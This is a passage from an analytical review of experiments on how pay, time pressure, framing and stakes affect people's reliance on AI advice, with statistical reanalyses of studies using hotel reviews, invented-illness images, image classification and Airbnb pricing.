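| 50% | 86% | $0.09 / $0.60 | $0.12 / $0.10 |
| 75% | 32% | $0.65 / $0.80 | $0.48 / $0.10 |
| 90% | 4% | $1.38 / $0.92 | $0.73 / $0.10 |

At participants' actual accuracy, the two blocks offered almost the same reward for getting one more review right, and the block labelled "low stakes" paid far more on average. But people got no feedback, so they responded to how accurate they thought they were. Someone who expected to be right 90 percent of the time would have seen a real difference between the blocks, while someone who knew they were guessing would not. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, so the data could show roughly how large the difference seemed to them.

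Haduong and Smith noted that three errors eliminated the high-stakes bonus, and argued that this made people more careful in that block than in the low-stakes one. That is plausible for the first few reviews, but a participant who suspects the bonus is gone has no financial reason to be careful with the rest.

Guaranteed pay weakened the incentive further. Haduong and Smith added a flat $5 to everyone's $5 base pay to reach a wage of $20 an hour. Participants who knew about the extra $5 could count on $10, while at most $3 depended on their judgments, apart from a separate bonus for a questionnaire about gambles.

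### What the 2024 version found

The table compares each form of pressure with ordinary pay in the same version of the study. The 2025 p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| | 2024: high stakes | 2024: low stakes | 2025: penalty for errors | 2025: time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | Higher (p = 0.008) | No clear difference (p = 0.530) | 5% lower with written reasons, higher with highlighted words, little change with neither | Lower with written reasons (p = 0.028) and with highlighted words |
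| RSR | No difference (p = 0.995) | Lower (p = 0.013) | 8% lower with written reasons (p = 0.016), 6% lower with no explanation, unchanged with highlighted words | Lower with written reasons (p = 0.009) and with highlighted words |
| Final accuracy, ordinary pay → pressure | 48% → 48% | 48% → 49% | 55% → 55% | 55% → 52% |

The claim that pressure improves decisions is based on the first column. When the AI offered the right answer, people in the high-stakes block, who were paid for performance, switched to it more often than people on fixed pay. They gave up right answers no more often. They changed 16.3 percent of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6 percent on fixed pay, but were no more accurate overall. They seem to have followed the AI more without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

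The differences in RAIR and RSR are also tiny. The 2024 paper measures them with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when a random score from one group is equally likely to be higher or lower than a random score from the other, and 1 when it is always higher. The correlation was 0.023 for the improvement in RAIR and −0.021 for the fall in RSR. With 45 people in one group and 40 in the other, a correlation of 0.023 would give a p-value of roughly 0.85, and a p-value of 0.008 would require a correlation of about 0.33. The analysis probably treated each answer as if it came from a different person, which makes chance differences look significant.

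The scores themselves are also doubtful. The average RAIR and RSR were between 0.06 and 0.10. By the definition that Haduong and Smith took from Schemmer and colleagues, an RSR of 0.10 would mean that people abandoned nine out of ten right answers when the AI disagreed. Participants changed too few answers for that to be true, so the published scores must have been calculated with a different formula.

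Haduong and Smith also used regressions, which estimate the effect of pay while allowing for other differences between people. In the first experiment, performance pay had only a weak association with higher RAIR (p < 0.1) and none with RSR. The second experiment, with 76 people, added explanations of the AI's verdicts. Haduong and Smith concluded that explanations had effects similar to those of pressure, that the two effects were not additive, and that explanations could increase overreliance. Across the regressions for both experiments, the only effect of pay marked as statistically significant was a lower RSR, which is in the same direction as the later version's result.

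### What the 2025 version found

The new experiment had a stronger incentive. The rule in the payment block was equivalent to starting with $4 and losing $1.30 for each error. Losses continued after the third error, so earnings for the block could fall below zero. Someone who was right 55 percent of the time could expect to earn $2.20 in the baseline block but lose 68 cents in the payment block. Participants needed 62 percent accuracy to break even in the payment block. The only protection was that Haduong and Smith topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour.

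Under the penalty, participants spent 40 percent longer on their first answer than in the baseline block, and 10 percent longer considering the advice. This serves as a manipulation check, since it suggests that they felt the pressure the researchers meant to create. The extra time barely improved accuracy, which was 54 percent instead of 52 before the advice and 55 percent in both blocks after it. People rarely do much better than chance at spotting these fake reviews, and several participants admitted to guessing. Unlike a maze, a hotel review may contain nothing that reveals the right answer, however carefully someone reads it.

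The penalty had a statistically significant effect only in the group of 101 people who saw written reasons. ChatGPT wrote these reasons after being told which verdict to justify, so wrong verdicts came with reasons too. In the baseline block, this group had a higher RSR than people who saw no explanation, but the penalty cancelled that advantage. The evidence is thin because each block contained only four reviews with wrong advice, and a typical participant initially judged about two of them correctly. If the 8 percent fall in RSR means percentage points, it is about 17 decisions in the whole group.

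Haduong and Smith's regressions do not support their broader conclusion that payment pressure harms both reliance and accuracy. In the regressions, "pressure" was associated with lower RSR (coefficient −0.17, interval −0.33 to −0.02) and lower accuracy (−0.03, interval −0.06 to −0.01), but had no clear effect on RAIR. On the original scales, these coefficients correspond to a fall of about 15 percent in RSR and 3 percent in accuracy. However, each regression has a single coefficient for three conditions, which suggests that the analysis numbered them in order (baseline, payment, time limit) and fitted a straight line.

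A line fitted across the three conditions can slope downward even when money has no effect. Average accuracy was 55 percent at baseline, 55 percent with the penalty and 52 percent with the time limit. A line through these values falls by about 0.03 per step on the regression's logarithmic scale, which matches the reported coefficient, but the decline comes entirely from the time limit.

The coefficients for explanations have a similar problem. The regressions link explanations to lower RSR and lower accuracy, but in direct comparisons, both were higher with written reasons than with no explanation. The results would agree if the analysis numbered the groups alphabetically, as GenAI (the written reasons), LIME (the highlighted words) and no explanation, because the negative sign would then mean that people did worse without the written reasons.

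People who said they trusted the AI more had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, which would mean they followed its advice less, the opposite of what one would expect. The analysis may have swapped the two measures, but nothing confirms this. The regressions also used the logarithms of RAIR and RSR. With so few relevant answers per person, many scores must be zero, and zero has no logarithm. The analysis must have replaced the zeros with a small number or left them out, and either choice can change the coefficients. The comparisons between blocks are therefore better evidence than the regressions.

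### Losses, gains and the default answer

A loss-framed bonus describes pay as money a person already has and can lose. The low-stakes block of the 2024 version offered $1 minus 10 cents per error. Haduong and Smith could have described the same payments as 20 cents plus 10 cents per right answer. People often mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, a tendency called loss aversion, so the loss framing may create more pressure.

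The wording makes no difference in the formula from Holstein and colleagues, because the formula adds the reward for a right answer to the penalty for a wrong one. In the 2025 version, this sum was 50 cents in the baseline block and $1.30 in the payment block. If avoiding the effort of thinking a review through is worth 10 cents to someone, they should rely on an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than they are in the baseline block, and up to 8 points less accurate in the payment block. For someone who counts each cent lost as two cents, the payment-block limit falls to 5 points. Both the larger sum and loss aversion should make people less willing to accept poor advice.

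Neither version can show how much loss framing contributed, because both changed the wording and the money at stake together. The 2024 version compared a loss-framed bonus with no bonus, and the 2025 version compared a reward with the same reward plus a penalty. A clean test would give two groups identical payments and describe them as gains to one group and losses to the other.

Haduong and Smith expected cautious people to respond more strongly to the pressure. They measured caution with the Holt-Laury survey, a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles. Every gamble pays something, so the survey measures aversion to risk but not to loss. In 2025 they added a personality questionnaire, on which 65 percent of participants scored as risk-loving, although 70 percent scored as risk-averse on the gambles. Neither measure is a good test of whether loss aversion explains the results.

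The two-step design may explain why a penalty made people switch more. In the maze experiment the easiest course was to accept the AI's answer, and money gave people a reason to do more. In the hotel study everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, and in the 2024 version the screen then showed that answer already filled in. The easiest course was to keep it. Let r be the probability that the AI is right when it disagrees with the participant, and k the effort of reconsidering and changing an answer. With γ and β again standing for the reward and the penalty, switching pays when

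$$(2r - 1)(\gamma + \beta) > k$$

Suppose a participant believes the AI is right in 55 percent of disagreements, and that changing an answer feels like losing 2 cents. With 10 cents at stake, she expects to gain 1 cent on average by switching, so she keeps her answer. With $1.30 at stake, she expects to gain 13 cents, so she switches. Larger stakes can therefore increase reliance in this design even among people who respond sensibly to money. Whether switching helps them depends on whether they are right about the AI, and here its advice was no better than chance.

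### A deadline is a different kind of pressure

Haduong and Smith predicted that people would use advice better under a financial penalty, which raises the value of a right answer, and worse under a time limit, which restricts how much work they can do to find it. Only the prediction about the time limit held.

The 30-second limit was about the average time people took per review in the other two blocks. Just reading the longest reviews could take the full 30 seconds. But participants hurried more than they needed to and finished in 20 seconds on average. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

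Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results to heavier reliance on the AI. This fits the fall in RSR, but heavier reliance would also have raised RAIR, which fell. In the groups with explanations, rushed participants more often gave up right answers and more often kept wrong ones, so they had become worse at judging the advice. Some may have relied more on the AI while others rushed and ignored it, but the averages don't show how many did each.

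In the time block, a right answer earned 50 cents only if it arrived in time, so the results combine the effects of having less time and fearing the loss of the reward. No block had both a time limit and the 80-cent penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the two pressures reinforce each other. Holstein and colleagues also combined a bonus with a deadline, but all their groups had the same five minutes, so the deadline cannot explain the differences between groups. It may still have affected the size of those differences, since every picture a participant solved alone left less time for the rest.

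*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tests time pressure more cleanly, because pay did not change with the deadline. Pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI's estimate and with and without time pressure. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Time pressure raised reliance on its estimates from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The increase is modest, but the participants had relevant training and the task was close to their normal work.

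Changing when the advice appears might reduce the harm. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues argue that systems for people in a hurry, such as emergency doctors, should adjust the timing of their help. Haduong and Smith suggest slowing down people who rely too much on the AI, since their participants had ten seconds to spare.

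### Why the conclusions changed

Chance and faulty analysis could account for much of the reversal. The 2024 improvement was tiny and its p-value is not credible. The broad harm from money reported in 2025 comes from regressions that mixed the effects of money and time. Apart from these results, each version shows only a small fall in RSR in some conditions.

The 2025 data can separate the effect of money from that of time, because the same people worked under each rule. People who saw no explanation in 2025 had the same kind of advice as people in the first 2024 experiment, but the penalty did not clearly raise the 2025 group's RAIR. Explanations therefore cannot be the whole reason the improvement disappeared.

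The effects of the other differences cannot be separated, because everything changed at once. The 2025 workers came from a different platform, and their reviews were about a fifth as long. The comparison group in 2024 had no reward for accuracy, whereas in 2025 even the baseline block paid 50 cents per right answer, which may already have produced most of the effort that pay can motivate. Everyone in 2025 also worked under every pay rule, so the contrast between blocks may have influenced them, as it may have in the maze experiment. In 2025, a penalty for every error replaced the bonus that ran out after three errors.

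The choice of reviews also changed. In the 2024 version, the AI called seven of 11 fake reviews genuine but only two of seven genuine reviews fake, so a participant inclined to believe reviews would have shared most of its errors. The high-stakes block also seems to have contained the same eight reviews for everyone, so a difference between the blocks could come from the reviews instead of the bonus. The 2025 version corrected both problems by balancing the types of review and randomly assigning reviews to the pay rules.

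The practice participants got may matter as much as their pay. In the 2025 version, they learned from feedback that the AI was wrong about one of two practice reviews. In the 2024 version, they had seen no AI advice before they began. If they assumed that the AI was usually right, a bonus gave them a reason to switch to its answer. People who had just seen it make a mistake had less reason to switch. Neither version measured how accurate participants expected the AI to be.

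## Diagnosing an invented illness: a frightening story and a larger bonus

Haduong and Smith created pressure with money and deadlines, while Johnson combined money with a story about an invented illness. People who read that the illness was life-threatening could earn a £4.50 bonus, and those who read that it was mild could earn £1.50. The higher-stakes group caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Johnson had expected them to catch more, as the cost-benefit account tested with mazes implies.

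### The Blockies task

Johnson built Blockies, a program that generates images of creatures made of eight blocks. The researcher controls how traits such as bone shape and posture vary, and chooses which ones count as symptoms. In this experiment, a creature had "Osteocuboid Degeneration" if it showed at least two symptoms. Studies with real medical images usually need doctors, who are expensive and hard to recruit. Online workers can learn the invented illness from a tutorial, and the researcher always knows the right answer.

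The AI, an image classifier trained for the task, correctly diagnosed 90 percent of ordinary test images but only 69 percent of those showing the creatures in more varied positions. Johnson took 40 images from the harder set, 28 of which the AI diagnosed correctly.

Participants first practised on 20 images, where they saw both the AI's suggestion and the true diagnosis. The AI was right on 14, so attentive participants could learn that it was often wrong. All participants then diagnosed the 40 main images alone, and then the same 40 in a different order with the AI's suggestions. The first six suggestions were always right, because Johnson did not want an early mistake to affect the rest of the session.

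This is a two-step design with a long gap between the steps. People in pilot studies did not notice that the images repeated, so they probably felt little need to defend their first answers. But after such a long gap, someone who guessed on a hard image may guess differently, and if the new guess happens to match the AI's answer, it counts as following the AI. A group that repeated the task without an AI would show how often this happens.

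### More time, more mistakes accepted

Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed data from 52, of whom 24 faced low stakes and 28 faced raised stakes. The table compares the four predictions with the results from the round with AI advice.

| Prediction for raised stakes | Result |
|---|---|
| More accurate diagnoses | No clear difference |
| Less overreliance | More overreliance (r = 0.27) |
| Longer decisions | Longer decisions (d = 0.44) |
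| Lower reported trust in the AI | No clear difference (median 3.38 in both groups, p = 0.23) |

An r of 0.27 means that a random person from the raised-stakes group will have a higher overreliance score than a random person from the other group about two times in three. That would be a sizeable effect if it held up. But with 52 people, it gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. Johnson also compared the groups on accuracy and underreliance, testing each at the 0.05 level, and after a standard correction for three tests the overreliance result would no longer be statistically significant.

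The evidence that decisions took longer is weaker than reported. Johnson describes the difference as statistically significant, but a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 normally gives a p-value of about 0.12.

With raised stakes, the median RAIR was higher (0.67 against 0.61, p = 0.51) and the median RSR was lower (0.33 against 0.42, p = 0.054), which both point towards more reliance in general. Such differences would nearly cancel out in the final score, so overreliance could increase while accuracy stayed the same. Suppose people are right 65 percent of the time alone, whether or not the AI is right, leaving about ten wrong answers that the AI could correct and eight right answers that it could spoil. Over the 40 images, the higher RAIR would gain them 0.6 of a right answer and the lower RSR would lose them 0.7.

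Johnson also looked at how reliance varied with decision time, but the estimates don't support the summary that participants were "increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased". When the AI was wrong and the person had first been right, an extra standard deviation of decision time went with about three times the odds of keeping the right answer in the low-stakes group (odds ratio 3.09). The interaction with raised stakes was 0.32, which gives an odds ratio of 0.99 for the raised-stakes group when multiplied by 3.09. People who took longer under raised stakes were therefore no more likely to defer, though they didn't show the extra self-reliance that came with longer decisions under low stakes.

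That self-reliance was not clearly good judgment, because people in the low-stakes group who took longer were also less likely to switch when the AI was right and they had been wrong (odds ratio 0.58). They tended to keep their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The estimates are imprecise, since the interval for the odds ratio of 3.09 runs from about 1 to 7. Participants also chose how long to spend, so the time may reflect how hard an image seemed or how sure they were, rather than causing them to keep or change an answer.

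### Four changes at once

The two groups differed in the story, the size of the bonus and the accuracy needed to earn it. The raised-stakes group also saw a warning on the screen while diagnosing. Any of these could have affected how people used the advice.

The accuracy threshold may matter most. With low stakes, participants kept the full £1.50 bonus if they got at least 75 percent right, and the bonus shrank to nothing at 60 percent. With raised stakes, they needed 90 percent to keep the full £4.50, and the bonus shrank to nothing at 75 percent. If the bonus shrank linearly between those points, the two rules paid as follows.

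| Right answers out of 40 | Low-stakes bonus | Raised-stakes bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (60%) | £0 | £0 |
| 28 (70%, same as the AI) | £1.00 | £0 |
| 30 (75%) | £1.50 | £0 |
| 32 (80%) | £1.50 | £1.50 |
| 34 (85%) | £1.50 | £3.00 |
| 36 (90%) | £1.50 | £4.50 |

Someone who agreed with the AI on every image would earn £1 under the low-stakes rule and nothing under the other. Below 80 percent accuracy, the "raised-stakes" group stood to earn less than the low-stakes group or, at 60 percent and below, the same nothing. (In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 and explained the deception.)

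Whether the higher threshold discourages reliance depends on how accurate people think the AI is. Someone who knows it is right 70 percent of the time has to be more accurate than the AI to reach the 75 percent needed to earn anything under the raised-stakes rule. She should look hard for its mistakes, or give up if she doubts she can reach the threshold.

Someone who believes that the AI is right 90 percent of the time, however, expects to earn the full bonus under the raised-stakes rule by agreeing with it every time, and she loses 75 pence each time she wrongly overrules it. Under the low-stakes rule, she can be wrong on ten images and still earn the full bonus, so she can risk following her own judgment. Six correct suggestions in a row at the start may have encouraged such confidence in the AI, despite its errors during practice. The higher threshold could then have increased overreliance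 even without the frightening story.

The story itself may have affected people's answers by making one kind of error seem worse. A person who fears missing a life-threatening illness may call more creatures ill, although the invasive treatment is a reason not to. If most of the AI's mistakes were false alarms, people who called more creatures ill would agree with more of those mistakes, which would raise the overreliance score even if they ignored the AI. Johnson's measures do not separate missed illnesses from false alarms.

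### Everyone said the task was important

After the task, participants rated its importance on a five-point scale, which was the closest thing to a manipulation check. The median was 5 in both groups (p = 0.69). Ratings ranged from 4 to 5 with low stakes and from 2 to 5 with raised stakes.

Most people in the low-stakes group had already given the highest rating or close to it, so the frightening story had almost no room to raise the score. People may also call a researcher's task important out of politeness, or because diagnosing illness sounds important however mild the illness is. The study therefore has no direct evidence that the raised-stakes group felt more was at stake, though the manipulation may still have worked. That group took longer to decide, which hints that it did, but the p-value for this difference is doubtful, and the on-screen warning or the harder target may have slowed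 people down.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a more informative check, for an experiment in which several AI advisors spoke in either a human-like or a machine-like way. The researchers asked 61 separately recruited people several questions about the advisors. The human-like advisors scored higher on questions such as whether they seemed to have intentions of their own. The two sets scored about the same on competence, which the researchers had not meant to change. In a similar check for Blockies, researchers could ask people how serious the illness seemed and how much they worried about losing the bonus. They could also ask how hard the target seemed and how accurate people expected the AI to be, to find out whether the manipulation had changed these as well.

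### Why higher stakes might increase reliance

Johnson suggests that people found the creatures hard to diagnose and could not tell whether their own judgments were sound, so under pressure they may have turned to the AI. Extra effort helps only if people can recognise an error, which is harder here than in a maze because a slightly bent spine may or may not count as a symptom. Researchers could test this explanation with Blockies by making the symptoms more or less obvious while keeping the stakes the same.

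Johnson also mentions diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a decision when someone else shares it. A person who fears harming a patient might feel less to blame for a mistake that the AI also made. The bonus gives no such reason to defer, because a wrong answer reduces it regardless of whose idea it was. If shared responsibility is the cause, the frightening story should increase reliance even when the bonus stays the same, and a larger bonus with the mild story should not. Johnson tested neither condition and did not report how confident or responsible people felt.

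With groups this small, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for this field. Finding no clear difference in accuracy or trust is therefore weak evidence that stakes don't affect them.

Exclusions could also have produced the main result. Johnson removed seven people for low engagement and one for corrupted data. If each group started with 30 people, six of the eight came from the low-stakes group. Higher stakes may keep people engaged, so removing the disengaged could leave an unusually careful low-stakes group to compare with an ordinary raised-stakes group. The low-stakes group would then appear to catch more of the AI's mistakes even if raising the stakes had made nobody more reliant. Repeating the analysis with the excluded people would be a simple check.

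### Soldiers and moderators

Researchers can also create stakes by changing the setting. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either a military operator deciding what to report on a battlefield or a social media moderator protecting children aged 13 to 17. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classification, said whether they agreed, and then learned the right answer. Their pay did not depend on their answers.

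The AI made at most one mistake, which was always a false alarm. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or minor. In an earlier study, 117 people had rated how severe the possible mistakes were. Combining two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no mistake as one) gave 16 conditions of about 23 people each.

Trust was lower after severe mistakes than after minor ones (3.03 vs. 3.27 on a five-point scale, p = 0.039). It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. Neither the setting (p = 0.12) nor any of its interactions with severity and timing (p ≥ 0.35) had a statistically significant effect on trust.

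Freel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting, because they found significant differences between pairs of conditions only there. A severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting compared with no mistake (p = 0.0003), and by 0.55 points in the social media setting (p = 0.34). But the second p-value is high only because it was corrected for multiple comparisons. Sixteen conditions make 120 pairs, so the correction multiplies each p-value by 120. Without the correction, the social media result would have a p-value of about 0.003, which is strong evidence that trust fell there too.

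To claim that the setting mattered, they needed to test whether 0.85 differs from 0.55. A rough calculation from their published variances gives a p-value of about 0.24. The experiment is good evidence that a severe final mistake damages trust, but the evidence that it does more damage on a battlefield is weak.

Part of any difference could also come from the questionnaire. Three of its 12 statements concern danger, such as "It is risky to interact with" the AI. A person may agree that using any AI on a battlefield is risky and still think that this one works well. If the trust score averages all 12 statements, with those about danger reversed, a one-point increase in agreement with those three would lower the score by 0.25, which is about as large as the effect of a severe mistake.

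### A new setting brings new beliefs

Freel and colleagues also used different images in the two settings, since a battlefield and a teenager's social media feed contain different threats. Even with identical images, the comparison would mix the effect of stakes with the effect of what people already believe about AI in each field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research linking distrust of governments and companies to distrust of AI. People who dislike the army or social media companies may bring that attitude to the experiment.

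Prior beliefs can change how people respond to the same mistake. Suppose one participant expects a military AI to be right 95 percent of the time, and another expects a social media AI to be right 80 percent of the time. (The figures are invented.) Each holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen 20 classifications. Both then see 13 right answers and one mistake. A rational update gives

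$$\frac{19 + 13}{20 + 14} = 94\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{16 + 13}{20 + 14} = 85\%$$

The military participant now thinks slightly less of her AI, and the moderator thinks better of hers. Neither calculation includes how harmful a mistake would be, but an observer could easily conclude that people are less forgiving when lives are at stake.

A more serious subject does not reliably lower trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated passages of advice and information, and trusted those on medicine and wellness (4.15) more than those on finance (3.85) or AI (3.84). They also rated the medical passages highest for likelihood, so the content may simply have seemed more plausible.

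Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compare settings more carefully in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*. They showed 166 people a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, and compared their ratings with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. In each study, the expert worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI monitoring the work automatically. They tested directly whether the effect of these arrangements differed between the two settings, instead of checking which results were significant in each.

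It did for perceived expertise (p = 0.002). On a seven-point scale, the technician scored 5.71 with automatic monitoring and 4.61 without AI, while the advisor scored between 5.67 and 5.87 in all three arrangements. The expert's own mistakes lowered ratings in both settings, with no clear difference between them.

Kim and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in expertise ratings to medical risk. People may expect different things of a technician and an advisor. In the condition without AI, the technician also had to check the scan against a reference book, which may have looked inexpert. The medical study used a short video, while the advising study was interactive, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two settings. Both studies measured what people thought of an expert, so they provide little evidence about whether patients or students would follow an AI's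 advice.

Researchers can measure people's prior beliefs by asking for them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. After each answer, they learned whether it was right and gave a new estimate.

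These estimates predicted whether people handed a question to the AI, and they carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of a task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. People also changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. So seeing fourteen images is unlikely to erase what someone already believed about military AI.

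With such estimates, Freel and colleagues could have compared soldiers and moderators who started with similar expectations. A cleaner experiment would keep the setting and images the same and change only the consequences of a mistake. For example, every participant could play a military operator, with some sorting images for a training archive and others for an imminent attack.

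## Pricing apartments: pay contracts and the description of the algorithm

Johnson changed the story, the bonus and the target together, and Freel and colleagues changed the images along with the setting. But in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same task and varied the pay rule and the description of the advisor separately. Their experiment had 1,489 participants, many more than the ones with mazes, hotel reviews or invented illnesses. People who earned more for accurate answers relied on the algorithm more, which was the right choice because its estimates were far better than theirs.

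### Nine groups

Each participant estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from listings that showed a photo, a description, review scores and a map. Two thirds of the participants worked in a two-step design, and the rest received no advice.

The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Greiner and colleagues trained it on real Vienna listings. It used facts such as the district, number of beds and average rating, but not the photo or text, so participants had some information the algorithm lacked.

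Each of the three advice conditions had three groups, which were paid differently. Fixed pay did not depend on the estimates, performance pay depended on the accuracy of a participant's own estimates, and tournament pay depended on how that accuracy compared with other people's. The nine groups had 142 to 186 people each.

Some participants read that their advice came from an AI algorithm. Others read that it came from "human-centered AI", which considers "not just numbers but also human experience and advice". The second description mentioned a random forest and five people with experience of pricing Airbnb apartments. The "human-centered" name and the five people always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

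### Harder work and more reliance

Among people with the plain AI description, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment (95 percent interval roughly 0.07 to 0.21) and by 0.09 over the last five (0.04 to 0.14). If someone first guessed 100 a night and then saw advice of 150, these increases would move their final estimate closer to the algorithm's price by 7 and 4.50, respectively.

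These figures use weights limited to between 0 and 1 and exclude 179 of the 9,890 estimates because the first estimate equalled the advice. The result holds without these limits, with performance pay raising the weight by 0.11 on average across all ten apartments.

Performance pay also made people work longer, by 24 seconds on the first apartment and about 7 seconds on average. Nearly all the extra time went into the first estimate. People with advice spent 6.4 seconds longer on that step under performance pay, but only 0.9 seconds longer on the final estimate, which is not clearly different from zero.

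In the maze experiment, people put in extra effort instead of using the AI's answer. In the Vienna experiment, people worked harder on their own answer and then gave more weight to the algorithm's, perhaps because even a careful look at a listing does not reveal the price. In the group with the plain AI description, the extra time did not make first estimates clearly more accurate. Spending longer may have made people realize how little they knew, though the results include no direct test of this.

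Under fixed pay, people who knew that advice was coming spent about six seconds less on their first estimate than people who had no advice. In two-step designs generally, the first answer may therefore be a poor substitute for an unaided baseline, because participants can put in less effort when they expect help.

### Competing against other people

Tournament pay also raised reliance, but more slowly. With the plain AI description, it added 0.05 to the weight of advice on the first apartment, an increase that could easily be chance, then 0.06 on the next four and 0.07 on the last five. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the gap between tournament and performance pay on the first apartment is real (p ≈ 0.005). The two contracts did not clearly differ on the last five apartments.

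A tournament can give people a reason to avoid good advice. Suppose ten people compete for one prize, and nine of them copy the algorithm's price of 100. If the tenth also says 100, she has a one in ten chance of winning the tie. If she says 101 instead, her estimate is slightly worse on average, but she wins whenever the true price is above 100.5. That happens almost half the time if the algorithm is as likely to be too low as too high.

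This reasoning works only if she expects the others to copy the algorithm, and few participants may have thought that far. The slow start under tournament pay fits the argument, but the later results suggest that participants wanted to be accurate more than they wanted to stand out.

Tournament pay seems to have helped most when people had only their own judgment. In the second to fifth tasks, it lowered the error of people without advice by about 10 points on the study's error scale, but made almost no difference to people who had the plain AI advice. Those tasks were one of three periods, and in the other two the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

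### A mention of experts helped only some people

The table shows how much more weight each group gave the advice than people with fixed pay and the plain AI description.

| Pay | Description of the advisor | First task | Tasks 2–5 | Tasks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AI and human experts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Performance | AI | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Performance | AI and human experts | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
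| Tournament | AI | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Tournament | AI and human experts | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Under fixed pay, mentioning experts added 0.09 to the weight of advice on the first apartment. Under performance pay, it changed the weight by −0.02. A researcher who used only one pay contract would therefore conclude either that people prefer algorithms with human input or that the description makes no difference, depending on the contract. Many experiments on wording pay a flat fee, and their effects might also shrink if participants were paid for accuracy.

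Pay for accuracy may cancel the effect of the description because it gives people more reason to consider how good the advice is, and the description gives them little information about that. Without such pay, they have little reason to think about which estimate is better, and a mention of experts is an easy reason to go along with the advice.

The time people took on the first apartment complicates this explanation. Performance pay added 24 seconds when the AI description was plain, but only about 3 seconds when it mentioned experts. Pay also raised the weight of advice by 0.14 with the plain description, but by only 0.03 with the one that mentioned experts. Reading about the experts may have reassured participants on performance pay enough that they saw less need to work.

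The evidence that pay cancels the effect of wording is also weaker than the first column of the table suggests. The difference between −0.02 and 0.09 is statistically significant on the first apartment (p ≈ 0.02), but the corresponding differences in the later tasks are not (p ≈ 0.2). The result also depends on how the analysis treats extreme values. Without the limits of 0 and 1, the mention of experts added about 0.07 under fixed pay and 0.06 under performance pay over the ten apartments. These effects are nearly equal, though the estimated difference is too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction under performance pay.

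The description's effect also varied with how familiar people were with the task. Among the 427 people who were more familiar, it added 0.10 under fixed pay and nothing under performance pay. Among the 562 who were less familiar, it added only 0.01 under fixed pay. One might have expected the reverse, since people who know little about a task have more reason to rely on a label. Greiner and colleagues split the sample in four ways, so this difference could be due to chance.

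### People used the algorithm more without finding it more credible

After the task, participants rated how much they had used the algorithm and how credible they found it. Performance pay raised reported use by 7.8 points, from a baseline of about 47, and tournament pay raised it by 8.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, performance pay raised credibility by only 0.2 points (interval about −0.2 to 0.6), and tournament pay raised it by 0.4, which was borderline statistically significant.

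A study that measured only trust could therefore have missed the effect of performance pay. An early abstract for the project was titled *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*. Greiner and colleagues later replaced "Trust" with "Reliance", which describes their main result better.

Mentioning experts produced a similar gap under fixed pay, raising the weight of advice without clearly raising credibility (0.28 points, standard error 0.20).

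That gap weakens a follow-up study in which Greiner and colleagues asked 1,516 people to imagine receiving advice from the "human-centered" algorithm. One group read the original description. The other five also read a sentence about how the experts and the model worked together, for example that the model predicted first and the experts then adjusted its prediction. Average credibility was between 6.1 and 6.2 in all six groups.

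Greiner and colleagues conclude that their results probably apply to many ways of combining human and machine judgment. But about 44 percent of the people who read an extra sentence did not recall the description correctly afterward. Equal credibility ratings also do not show that people would rely on all six versions equally, because in the main experiment reliance changed while credibility ratings barely did.

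Among people without advice, performance pay lowered enjoyment of the task by 0.6 points and tournament pay lowered it by 0.9. People in the tournament who had AI advice enjoyed the task about as much as people with fixed pay and no advice, so advice may have made the competition less unpleasant even when it did not change what people relied on.

### Why more reliance was right here

When two estimates are both unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the best average of them gives the advice a weight of

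$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

Here σ_H and σ_A are the typical sizes of the person's and the algorithm's errors. If the person is typically off by 40 and the algorithm by 15 (invented figures), the best weight on the algorithm's estimate is 1,600/1,825, or 0.88. Someone who weights the two estimates equally is relying on the algorithm too little.

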